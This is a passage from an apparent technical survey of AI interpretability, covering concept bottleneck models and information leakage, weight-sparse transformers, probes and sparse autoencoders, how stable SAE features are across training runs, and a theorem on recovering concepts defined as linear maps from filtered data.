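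Mutual information, written I, can measure this leakage. It is the average reduction in uncertainty about one quantity, in bits, from learning another. A quarter of the patients have severe arthritis, so the initial uncertainty about the label Y is 0.81 bits. Once we know whether a patient truly has a spur (C), 1 bit of uncertainty remains for patients with a spur, whose chances of severe arthritis are even, and none remains for the others. The average is 0.5 bits, so I(C; Y) = 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits. The score Ĉ leaves no uncertainty, so I(Ĉ; Y) = 0.81 bits. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* defines task leakage as the case where I(Ĉ; Y) is greater than I(C; Y), which it is here by 0.5 bits.

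Trained models show the same behaviour. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicted "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". The paper's leakage measure starts with the concepts least correlated with the label, which should be nearly useless for predicting it, and adds the others in order of increasing correlation. At each step, it compares the label accuracy achieved with predicted concepts to that achieved with the true ones, and counts any advantage for the predicted concepts as leakage.

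*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs on leakage, the extra information a predicted concept gives about the label compared with the concept's true value. An ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052. Concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a vector instead of a single number, scored 0.098, and a design that represents concepts by probability distributions scored 0.108. An energy-based design scored 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts, so a low leakage score is not evidence that the concepts explain the prediction. These figures come from one training run per design. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found that the stability of such a measure depends on the classifier used to estimate it, and they tested theirs mainly on synthetic data.

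The simplest remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before f receives it. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes this as preventing leakage but reducing predictive performance. In the hospital example, rounding makes the two kinds of patients with spurs indistinguishable, and the best possible accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. The lost 25 points came from the scanner mark. A joint model could still encode hidden information by giving some concepts the wrong value, but that would lower its concept accuracy, which people can check.

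Independent training also helps, because f learns from true labels and so never learns to exploit the difference between 0.7 and 0.9. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) similarly replaces the scores with a written caption and keeps the captioning stage independent of the classifier. These remedies don't supply the missing information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) observes that the chosen concept set fundamentally limits how far anyone can ease the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. If the hospital added "image from the specialist clinic" as a concept, the model would regain its accuracy and a reader could see what it relied on.

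### Bottlenecks fitted to pretrained networks

Labelling concepts by hand is expensive, and training a large network from scratch is even more expensive. Many researchers therefore fit a concept bottleneck to a pretrained network, which combines the two routes.

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) traces how these hybrids developed. To build a post-hoc concept bottleneck, a researcher starts with a trained network and a set of labelled examples for each concept, such as "black wings". The researcher trains a linear probe for each concept, and a simple classifier then predicts a bird's species from the probes' scores.

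Another version replaces the labelled examples with CLIP, a pretrained model that maps images and text into the same vector space. As *Coreset Selection via LLM-based Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) describes it, a language model proposes concepts for the task, CLIP turns each concept's name into a vector, and the concept's score is the similarity between that vector and the image's vector. This works only with CLIP's own image encoder. Label-free concept bottlenecks work with other networks, using a CLIP-based tool to train a concept layer on top of them without hand-made labels.

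The new classifier's only inputs are the concept scores, so its predictions must depend on them, whereas the original network may not use the information a probe finds in it. However, the explanation applies only to the new classifier, because the original network may have made its predictions differently.

The scores also reflect whatever the pretrained model associates with a phrase. CLIP might give a photograph of a crow a high score for "black wings" even if the wings are hidden, because captions of crows often mention them. And if the designer adds a bypass around the concepts to recover lost accuracy, the classifier can make its predictions largely without them. *Caption Bottleneck Models* warns that such shortcuts produce accurate models with unfaithful explanations.

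### Concept bottlenecks in language models

Researchers have only recently begun to treat concepts as a design principle for large language models, as *From Found to Designed* (2026) notes. This may be because predicting the next word of arbitrary text can depend on almost anything, whereas classifying birds takes a hundred or so concepts.

Sun and colleagues first built bottlenecks for text classification using RoBERTa, a small pretrained language model. ChatGPT generated 208 to 476 concepts for each of four datasets, and a separate model scored how similar each text was to each concept. The resulting classifiers' accuracy was within about half a percentage point of that of ordinary fine-tuned classifiers on all four datasets, and slightly higher on two. On restaurant and business reviews, for example, the bottleneck was 98.1% accurate and the ordinary model 97.8%.

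These accuracies are weaker evidence against a trade-off than they seem, because without a step called automatic concept correction, accuracy was about 3.5 points lower on average. ChatGPT had proposed a separate list of concepts for each class, and this step sets a concept's training score to zero whenever the text belongs to a different class from the concept. A negative review that praises the food would therefore get a zero for "amazing flavors". This trains the concept neurons partly to predict the class, which is a form of leakage, though Sun and colleagues present the step as a way to fix inaccurate scores. They also asked people to rate how well concept names fitted the texts that most activated the neurons. The average rating was 4.1 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for a bottleneck that combined two earlier methods.

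For text generation, Sun and colleagues used Llama3-8B and only a handful of concepts, such as four news topics. These are too few to determine every word, so the researchers added a layer of unlabelled neurons as a bypass. To stop the bypass from taking over the concepts' role, they trained a classifier to detect the concepts in it and trained the bypass to make the classifier fail. Turning up the neuron for a news topic then produced text on that topic 85% of the time, compared with 52% without this adversarial training. The text was less fluent as measured by perplexity, which is lower when another language model can predict the text more easily. Perplexity was higher than for the ordinary fine-tuned model on three of four datasets, including 13.0 against 6.6 on reviews. Sun and colleagues consider differences of this size unimportant.

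Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, at the company Guide Labs, applied the idea on a much larger scale. Their Steerling-8B is a language model with 8 billion parameters that learns by filling in masked words. An automated system labelled over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with more than 33,000 concepts, and the developers trained the model with these labels from the start. A concept module sits between the main network and the final layer, which gives each candidate word a score called a logit. The module splits every logit into contributions:

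logit = sum of concept contributions + residual.

If "sports" contributes 2.1 to the logit for "goal", other concepts contribute 0.4, and the residual contributes 0.5, the logit is 3.0. Removing "sports" lowers it by exactly 2.1, so nobody has to estimate a concept's effect on the logit. This breakdown does not explain how the main network decided that the text was about sports, and Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim to make the whole model understandable.

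Steerling-8B's developer reports that the model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Because those models differ in many ways, this comparison can't show how much the concepts themselves affect performance. For a better test, the developer trained a series of smaller models with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The module reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. Larger models also predicted concepts more accurately and relied less on the residual. All these measurements come from the developer, but if other groups confirm the result, it would be the strongest evidence so far against a trade-off that grows with scale.

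*Steerling-8B*, a forum post about the model's release, objects that training activations to match concept labels could make the model look interpretable without the named concepts driving its decisions. The exact split answers part of this objection, because the module's variables do affect the output, but it does not guarantee that their names are right. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable named "sports" that also encodes gender. The effect of removing the variable could still be calculated correctly, but its name would mislead anyone using it to check for bias.

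### Sparse models that people name afterwards

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI designed language models to be understandable without choosing any concepts in advance. During training, they repeatedly set all but the largest weights to zero, until only about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many neurons.

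The researchers trained these models on Python code and studied 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they pruned the model to the smallest circuit (a set of connected components) that could still do it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with the same training loss. In the quotation-mark circuit, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

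For another task, they found that the model counted nested brackets by averaging a signal over the text so far. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause errors. It did, which supports their explanation more strongly than plausibility alone would.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues doubt that they will ever match the most capable models. They also struggled to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

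Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, tested these claims with mixed results. Drori trained similar models on simple stories and mostly replicated the finding of smaller circuits. But pruning could also find circuits for behaviour that the model did not have. For example, it found a circuit of about 30 components that answered "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, with over 95% accuracy. In another test, a pronoun had to match the first of two names. The names in the pruning examples always had opposite genders, and many pruned circuits chose the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. These circuits failed when both names had the same gender, although the full model got 81% of those cases right. Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, and leaves open whether sparse training makes models easier to understand.

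Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided pruning by testing one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, found the words where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the word is *import* or *from*". They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. If the rule is good, this recovers most of the lost performance, and restoring the weight everywhere else recovers little. On new text, rules held up reliably for 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6% in Drori's, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparse training seems to make weights easier to interpret, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no reliable rule, and the rules describe only when a weight matters, not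 what it computes.

Because sparse models need so much compute, Gao and colleagues also tried using a small one to explain an ordinary model. They trained it alongside the ordinary model, with learned maps that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change back, the ordinary model became much more likely to output the other type. A second example, about whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well.

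## What can be read out of a finished foundation model, and is the reading unique?

Analysts have two main ways to look for concepts in the activations of a finished model. In a supervised analysis, they start from a named concept with labelled examples and look for a matching direction. In an unsupervised analysis, they first break the activations into parts and then work out what the parts mean.

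### Starting from a named concept

A probe computes p = σ(w·a + b), the estimated probability that a text contains the concept. To fit it, the analyst labels each text with y = 1 if the concept is present and y = 0 if it is absent, then adjusts w and b to minimise the average of

−y · ln p − (1 − y) · ln(1 − p).

The loss is largest for confident mistakes. For a text without the concept, it is 0.92 when p = 0.6 and 4.6 when p = 0.99. With a small penalty on large weights, this loss has a single minimum, so refitting the probe to the same examples gives the same w.

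Different methods can still extract different directions from the same examples. Suppose the first entry of an activation is c + n, where c is 1 for texts about baseball and 0 for others, and n measures how formal the text is, which is unrelated to the topic and averages 0. The second entry is n alone. The best probe is w = (1, −1), because subtracting the second entry from the first leaves c. The difference between the average activations for the two kinds of text is (1, 0), because n averages 0 for both kinds.

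Both (1, 0) and (1, −1) detect baseball, but only (1, 0) is a clean steering vector, because adding (1, −1) also lowers the second entry, which later layers may process as a change in formality. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) apply the same reasoning to sparse autoencoders. They consider the vectors that rebuild the activation a better representation of a concept than the vectors that detect features.

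### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

An analyst without a list of concepts might start by examining single neurons, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more concepts than an activation has entries, by giving them directions that are not exactly at right angles. In two dimensions, for example, three directions can be 120 degrees apart. If only the first concept is present, with strength 1, a reading along the second direction gives −0.5 instead of 0. This interference can be much smaller in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a huge number of directions can be nearly at right angles, and it does less harm when few concepts are present at once.

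A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover these directions. Its encoder turns an activation a into a long list of strengths z, and its decoder rebuilds the activation:

z = ρ(W_enc·a + b_enc) and â = W_dec·z + b_dec.

The list z is much longer than a, but the function ρ sets most of its entries to zero. Each column of W_dec is one vector in the dictionary. Researchers call such a vector, together with its strength, a feature. Training minimises

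‖a − â‖² + λ · P(z),

where the first term is the reconstruction error and P(z) is a sparsity penalty, such as the sum of the strengths (an L1 penalty) or the number of strengths that are not zero. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest strengths and so needs no penalty.

Suppose an activation is (3, 0.1, 2.5) and a TopK SAE with k = 2 has five features. For simplicity, let the encoder score each feature by the dot product of its vector with the activation.

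| Feature | Dictionary vector | Score | Strength kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball | (1, 0, 0) | 3.00 | 3 |
| Past tense | (0, 0, 1) | 2.50 | 2.5 |
| French | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 2.06 | 0 |
| Law | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1.88 | 0 |
| Cooking | (0, 1, 0) | 0.10 | 0 |

The decoder rebuilds the activation as 3·(1, 0, 0) + 2.5·(0, 0, 1) = (3, 0, 2.5), with an error of 0.1² = 0.01. French and law score highly only because their vectors overlap with the other two, and the sparsity rule removes them. Adding cooking with strength 0.1 would make the reconstruction perfect, but in an SAE with a penalty of 0.05 for each active feature, it would reduce the error by 0.01 and increase the penalty by 0.05.

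To steer with a feature, the analyst fixes its strength and decodes again. Jørgensen and Hansen follow the common practice of adding back what the SAE did not reconstruct, so that steering changes nothing else. Setting law to 4 in the example gives (5.4, 3.2, 2.5), and adding back the missing (0, 0.1, 0) gives (5.4, 3.3, 2.5).

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used a standard automated procedure to name the features in the table after training. They gave a language model 40 examples of a feature's activity and asked for a short description. To score the description, they asked the model to use it to tell texts that activate the feature from an equal number that do not. The average accuracy was 0.72, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

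### What analysts have found

Researchers have trained SAEs on models as large as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) write that the features tend to match colours, textures and objects in vision models, and characters, words and grammatical patterns in language models. They also list practical uses, such as checking models and datasets for hidden biases and suggesting factors worth studying in scientific and medical data. The features that Paulo and Belrose describe include one for adverbs of frequency, such as "often", and one for percentage signs.

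These descriptions show that a feature's activity follows a pattern people can recognise, but they are weaker evidence that the network learned the concept. Heap and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that the usual scores don't distinguish a trained language model from one with random weights. This is probably because the text itself has patterns. Even a random network turns the same word into similar activations, so an SAE can find a feature for percentage signs there too. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely using random networks as a baseline and measuring how abstract a feature is.

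*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, selects concepts by their effect on what the model writes, instead of by labels or sparsity. Its "Jacobian lens" measures the effect of activations on later outputs, averaged over many contexts, and so identifies the concepts that a model is ready to put into words (Bownds, 2026, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*). The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe the result as a reportable part of the activations in a band of intermediate layers. The method has the advantage of tying each concept to an effect on the output from the start, but by the study's own account, most of the model's processing lies outside this reportable part.

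### Labels against dictionaries

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised and unsupervised methods on the same concepts. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Google language models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from the automatic labels of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for these models. Another language model wrote training texts for each concept, and the supervised methods learned from 144 labelled examples per concept.

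One task was to detect the concept in new texts, including difficult ones that used a related word in another sense. The score was the probability that a text with the concept ranked above a text without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The other task was to steer the model towards the concept while it answered ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that mentions the concept in every sentence but ignores the instruction scores 0.

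| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, feature chosen using the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE, feature chosen by its automatic label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Fine-tuning with a small set of added weights (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |

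ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method, trains a single vector to both detect and steer. Prompting means asking a language model whether the concept is present for detection, and instructing the model to include it for steering.

The supervised methods detected concepts far better than the SAEs did with their automatic labels. However, a simple classifier that counted words scored 0.914 without using the model's internal representations. High detection scores on this benchmark are therefore weak evidence about those representations. Wu and colleagues note that word counts can exploit statistical quirks of machine-written text.

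The two SAE rows suggest that many of the dictionaries contained a good detector, but that the automatic label pointed to the wrong feature. Choosing the feature with labelled examples raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. The gap between detection and steering is clearer for the probe, which was among the best detectors but one of the worst steering methods. The baseball example above gives one possible reason. A vector that cancels out unrelated variation when used to read an activation introduces such variation when added to one.

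Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the SAEs performed poorly partly because of their labels, which often describe single words rather than broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen tested better labels. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and matched each feature to the tag that best fitted its activity. They filtered for features with a direct effect on the model's output, though this mattered little, and kept the 50 best matches for each forum. On several forums, steering Gemma-2-9B with these features worked about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but less well than prompting.

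This shows that some SAE features steer well, but not that an SAE will contain a good feature for any concept someone needs, since Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches and AxBench started from a fixed list. The tags may also be easier concepts, because prompting did better on them too. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering a form of "controlled damage" to the model and recommend it more for research than for products.

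If someone already knows the concept and can collect a hundred or so examples, a supervised method needs fewer resources and usually works better. The main reason to use an SAE is to find concepts that nobody thought to list. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) gives the same advice. But whether an SAE discovers something about the model depends on whether another SAE would find it too.

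### Training the dictionary again

Paulo and Belrose tested this by training nine SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Each SAE had 32,768 features and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The SAEs differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights.

Two SAEs can contain the same features in a different order, so the researchers first paired them up using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They measured similarity as the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. They made one pairing from the encoder vectors and another from the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7, which means an angle of at most about 46 degrees. That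 is close for a space with hundreds of dimensions, where two random directions are almost always near 90 degrees.

By this count, two SAEs shared only 42% of their features. For Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model whose SAEs had about 131,000 features, the figure was 30%. On average, about 35% of the features in each of the nine Pythia SAEs had no match in any of the other eight. Most pairs were either close matches or nearly unrelated, so the threshold did not create the split between shared and unshared features.

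Some of the unmatched features were meaningful. Features that appeared in more of the SAEs had better descriptions on average, but some that appeared in only one had very good ones. For example, one SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. The closest available match in another SAE responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. Any single run therefore misses some features that people would find meaningful.

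The overlap depended on how the SAEs were designed and trained. Larger dictionaries shared fewer features, and so did SAEs that allowed more features to be active at once. Longer training increased the overlap. On GPT-2, SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more features than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of smaller GPT-2 SAEs with an L1 penalty had reported overlaps above 90%.

Paulo and Belrose first released these results in January 2025. A few months later, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argued in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* that much better consistency was possible. They also used Pythia-160M, with 16,384 features and three runs for each design, and chose the settings that gave the most consistent results. TopK SAEs scored 0.80 on a version of the MCC, the average cosine between paired decoder vectors.

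This score conflicts less with the 42% figure than it appears to, because 0.80 is an average cosine, not the share of features that recurred. For example, the average would be 0.80 if 70% of the features recurred exactly and the other pairs had a cosine of 0.33. Song and colleagues also used a smaller dictionary and did not require the encoder vectors to match.

Their most useful result is that common features recur more reliably than rare ones. The rarest features, active on at most 2.4 tokens in a million, had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 with their partners, while the most common, active on more than 26,700 in a million, had 0.96. A concept that matters for safety but seldom appears in text, such as instructions for a specific weapon, is thus among the least likely to get a stable feature. Features with similar vectors also had similar meanings. When a language model rated the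 similarity of paired features' descriptions from 1 to 10, the pairs with the most similar vectors averaged 8.3 and those with the least similar averaged 1.7.

The two studies do disagree about architecture. Paulo and Belrose found TopK the less stable design, while Song and colleagues found it the most stable. (Song and colleagues attribute the 30% overlap to standard SAEs, but it came from TopK ones.) Dictionary size may partly explain the disagreement. Choi and colleagues generated artificial 768-dimensional activations from known dictionaries and measured how well SAEs recovered the true vectors. With 3,072 vectors, the average cosine similarity was 0.98 for both TopK and L1-penalised SAEs. With 6,144 vectors it was 0.81 for TopK and 0.97 for the L1 design, and with 12,288 it was 0.18 and 0.37 respectively. Song and colleagues had found TopK far better in an artificial test with only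 16 vectors.

The results on artificial data are also worrying because both designs failed once the dictionary was large, even though Choi and colleagues had built the data as sparse sums of dictionary vectors, exactly as SAEs assume. Nobody knows how many concepts a real language model represents, or whether it represents them all this way.

### Why several dictionaries fit equally well

The loss rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features. It doesn't measure whether those features match human concepts, and different dictionaries can achieve the same loss. In the simplest case, the dictionary is too small. Suppose chess and sailing compete for its one remaining vector, and are equally common in the data and equally strong when present. The loss is the same whichever one the SAE represents, so the random starting weights determine which it learns. Song and colleagues simulated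 this with 800 true features and a dictionary with room for 80. The dictionaries from separate runs matched with an average cosine similarity of only 0.60.

SAEs also disagree when they have more vectors than there are features to represent. With 160 vectors for 80 true features, the SAEs recovered the true features well, with an average cosine of 0.95, but agreed with one another at only 0.77. The spare vectors had no particular feature to represent, and several could reasonably match the same true feature. In a language model, a larger SAE may likewise replace one baseball feature with separate features for players, rules and scores. The same SAE can have too many vectors for some concepts and too few for others, because common concepts receive more than their share.

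A more basic problem is that an SAE can reconstruct activations perfectly and still mix concepts that always occur together. Suppose baseball has the vector (1, 0) and past tense has (0, 1), and both are always active with strengths between 1 and 3. The vectors (0.95, 0.32) and (0.32, 0.95), which are roughly (3, 1) and (1, 3) scaled to length 1, can reconstruct all the same activations. For example, (2, 2) is 1.58 times the first plus 1.58 times the second. A TopK SAE with k = 2 has zero error with either pair of vectors, although each vector in the second pair mixes the two concepts.

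An L1 penalty breaks this tie in favor of the mixed dictionary, which is the wrong one. The original strengths for (2, 2) add up to 4, but the mixed strengths add up to only 3.16. The reduction is 21% for every activation in the example, so the mixed dictionary always has the lower loss. Retrained SAEs might then all learn the same wrong dictionary, so agreement between runs is necessary but not sufficient for recovering the true concepts. In Choi and colleagues' simulations, however, agreement between runs and recovery of the true concepts were closely correlated (0.90 for the dictionary vectors).

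Even when one dictionary has the lowest loss, training may not find it. Paulo and Belrose attribute this to the loss having many local minima, unlike a probe's loss. Once a vector represents chess, moving it slowly towards a concept that would reduce the loss more may first increase the loss, so gradient-based training leaves it where it is. They suggest that TopK makes this worse, because a tiny change in the scores can switch one feature off and another on.

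Song and colleagues adapt an older theorem to show that the dictionary is unique under strict conditions. Each activation must be an exact sum of at most k dictionary vectors, no two such combinations can give the same activation, and the data must cover enough different combinations. Every dictionary that fits perfectly is then the same up to order and scale. A sufficient number of examples is k times the square of the number of ways to choose k features from the dictionary. With 16,384 features and k = 2, that is about 36 quadrillion, whereas Song and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens. Fewer examples may be enough, but the theorem still does not cover real SAEs, because they do not reconstruct activations perfectly.

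A stable dictionary would not make the reading unique either, because two encoders can use the same dictionary differently. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that for some dictionaries, every encoder has an alternative that reconstructs the activations equally accurately but sometimes turns on different features. One SAE might then mark a sentence as about law when the other does not, even though both have the same vector for law. Both Nelson et al. and Choi et al. propose new designs to make dictionaries and their use more consistent.

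### When a non-unique dictionary is good enough

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses. Joshi and colleagues describe a broader movement that judges an interpretation by how well it serves a purpose. A road map and a geological map divide the same land differently, and each can be accurate. Whether this pragmatic defense works for SAEs depends on what someone wants to do with the features.

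A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works well for generating hypotheses. Suppose an SAE trained on a hiring model has a feature that responds to women's colleges. An auditor can collect new applications, change only the college and see whether the model's ratings change. The result does not depend on whether another SAE would have found the same feature. Retraining the SAE with several seeds even helps, because each run may suggest a hypothesis the others missed.

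An SAE also works for detecting or steering one concept, as long as the analyst tests the chosen vector on new data. The vector stays fixed once the SAE is trained, and a monitor that reliably catches fraudulent messages is useful even if it is one of many possible monitors. However, the supervised methods in AxBench are usually better for this purpose.

The reply fails when the conclusion depends on the dictionary being complete. Some researchers have hoped to list all of a model's features in order to verify, for example, that it will never lie. If an SAE has no feature for deception, the model may not represent deception, or this training run may have missed it. About a third of the features in one SAE were missing from eight others, so the second explanation is hard to dismiss, particularly for a concept that is rarely active.

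Researchers also need stable features to build on earlier work. Song and colleagues point out that people must reinterpret the features whenever they retrain an unstable SAE, and that an explanation of how features combine to produce an answer is hard to check if the features change from run to run. They accept single runs for exploration but want researchers to report consistency scores before making stronger claims.

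Comparisons between models are especially easy to get wrong. If an analyst trains one SAE on a model before safety training and another afterwards, and half the features differ, safety training may have caused few of those differences. Training two SAEs on the same model with different seeds would show how much difference to expect from chance alone. Using the same seed can make results look more stable than they are. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, and they suspect this explains an earlier finding that features matched well between neighbouring layers.

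## How can one definition of a concept connect the two routes?

The loss that trains a sparse autoencoder does not define a concept, so a dictionary whose entries people would recognise may score no better than one whose entries they would not. Rajendran and colleagues start by defining a concept as a linear map on a latent space, then prove what data a researcher needs to recover it. They take the linearity from post-hoc analysis, which has often found that weighted sums of a foundation model's activations track properties such as sentiment, while single entries mean little. They take the demand for a proof from causal representation learning.

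### A concept as a linear map

As before, X = f(Z), where Z is now a list of d_z numbers. Rajendran and colleagues call a one-dimensional concept an atom and represent it by a vector a. The weighted sum

b = ⟨a, Z⟩ = a₁Z₁ + a₂Z₂ + …

is the photograph's valuation, which measures how strongly it shows the concept.

In a three-dimensional latent space, redness could be the atom a = (1, 0.5, 0). A photograph with latent values (2, −2, 4) then has redness 2 − 1 + 0 = 1, and so does one with latent values (1, 0, −3). The points with redness 1 form a plane, and the points with redness 3 form a parallel plane.

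For a concept with several dimensions, the atoms form the rows of a matrix A. An input satisfies the concept with valuation b, now a list of numbers, if AZ = b. For small, dark red objects, A has one row for redness, whose entry in b is high, and one for size, whose entry is low.

Under this definition, colour does not have to be one of the latent variables. The rotated variables from the first example, U₁ = (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2 and U₂ = (Z₂ − Z₁)/√2, each mix colour with size, but colour is still the weighted sum 0.71·U₁ − 0.71·U₂. Causal representation learning would count this rotation as a failure, but here the researcher can still recover colour by finding the right weights.

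Rajendran and colleagues also don't claim that Z contains the true causes of the data, which people might not find meaningful. People also keep inventing concepts, such as the mobile phone, which did not exist a hundred years ago. The aim is therefore to learn only the function that turns a photograph x into its valuations, A·f⁻¹(x), for a few chosen concepts. *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024), the conference version of the same paper, describes this as giving up the "true" generative factors in exchange for the concepts that matter for an application.

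### Filtering instead of intervening

Most theorems on causal representation learning rely on experiments that change the system. Rajendran and colleagues instead condition on a concept, selecting inputs by their valuation for that concept. In their example, someone starts with a large base dataset and keeps the photographs that look red.

People judge redness imprecisely, so the collector sees only a noisy estimate, ⟨a, z⟩ + ε, where the noise ε has density q. She keeps a photograph when the estimate equals her target b. By Bayes' theorem, the latent values of the remaining photographs have the density

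p_C(z) ∝ p(z) · q(b − ⟨a, z⟩),

where p is the density in the base dataset and ∝ means "is proportional to". Rajendran and colleagues call this the concept conditional distribution. The noise also removes a mathematical difficulty, because the chance that a photograph has a redness of exactly 1 is zero.

The formula acts as a rule for keeping photographs. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with variance 1 and the target redness is 1. If the collector keeps every photograph with redness 1, she keeps 61% of those with redness 0 or 2, 14% of those with redness 3 and 1% of those with redness 4. When she filters on several atoms at once, she multiplies the fractions for each atom together.

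The berries from the earlier section show how filtering differs from intervening. Their size Z₂ has variance 1, and their colour is Z₁ = Z₂ + ε₁, so larger berries are redder. A researcher who wants red berries, with colour around 3, could get them in three ways:

| Method | Average colour | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Keep berries by a noisy estimate of colour, with target 3 and noise variance 1 | 2 | 1 |
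| Choose berries so that their colours follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Dye berries at random, so that their colours follow the same Gaussian | 3 | 0 |

The noisy filter gives a result below 3 because very red berries are rare, so many that look like a 3 are really a 2. Rajendran and colleagues consider a version of each method as a possible definition, though their version of dyeing only loosely corresponds to an intervention. They chose the noisy filter because it is closest to how people collect data.

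Filtering has a mathematical advantage too. Although it changed the average size of the berries, the log-ratio of the two densities does not contain size at all:

ln p_filter(z) − ln p(z) = −½(z₁ − 3)² + constant.

The corresponding ratio for dyed berries was ½z₂² − z₁z₂, which contains both variables because dyeing breaks the link between them. A filter on colour keeps that link and only reweights the berries by colour, so the researcher doesn't need to know whether or how colour and size influence each other.

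Filtered data is also easier to get than interventional data. Hospitals admit patients according to the severity of their condition, and people can use captions to sort photographs by what they show. Rajendran and colleagues point out that some concepts, such as psychological traits, cannot be set at will, and that a perfect intervention must isolate one factor's mechanism from all the others. Without a causal model, it may not be clear what intervening on a concept means, but anyone who can judge how well an example fits a concept can filter data by it.

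### Five assumptions and a guarantee

The researcher has the base dataset and m filtered datasets, and wants to recover n atoms. The theorem makes five assumptions:

1. The mixing function f is injective and differentiable. It can otherwise have any shape.
2. The atoms are linearly independent, so none is a weighted sum of the others. Every filter uses some of these atoms, and every atom appears in at least one filter.
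3. The filter noise is Gaussian with mean 0 and the same variance σ² throughout. The proof also works if each atom has its own variance, as long as it is the same in every dataset.
4. The filters are diverse. Let M be a table with a row for each filtered dataset and a column for each atom, containing 1/σ² where the dataset filters on the atom and 0 elsewhere. Let B be the same table with each non-zero entry multiplied by the filter's target. M must have rank n, and there must be weights v, one for each dataset, such that vᵀM = 0 while every entry of vᵀB is non-zero.
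5. For any two atoms i and j, some dataset filters on i but not on j.

The fourth assumption is that some weighted combination of the datasets cancels the filters but not their targets. This requires at least n + 1 filtered datasets. Rajendran and colleagues prove that n + 1 are almost always enough if any n rows of M are linearly independent and the targets are drawn at random from a continuous range. The base dataset brings the total to n + 2.

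Under these assumptions, any two models that reproduce all the datasets must agree on the concepts. Once their atoms are in the same order, their valuations of a photograph x satisfy

b̃ᵢ(x) = λᵢ · (bᵢ(x) + sᵢ),

where the scale λᵢ is not zero and neither λᵢ nor the shift sᵢ varies between photographs. If one model gives three photographs redness 0, 1 and 3, another might give them 2, 4 and 8, with λ = 2 and s = 1. It cannot give them 0, 1 and 27, which many theorems for nonlinear mixing would allow.

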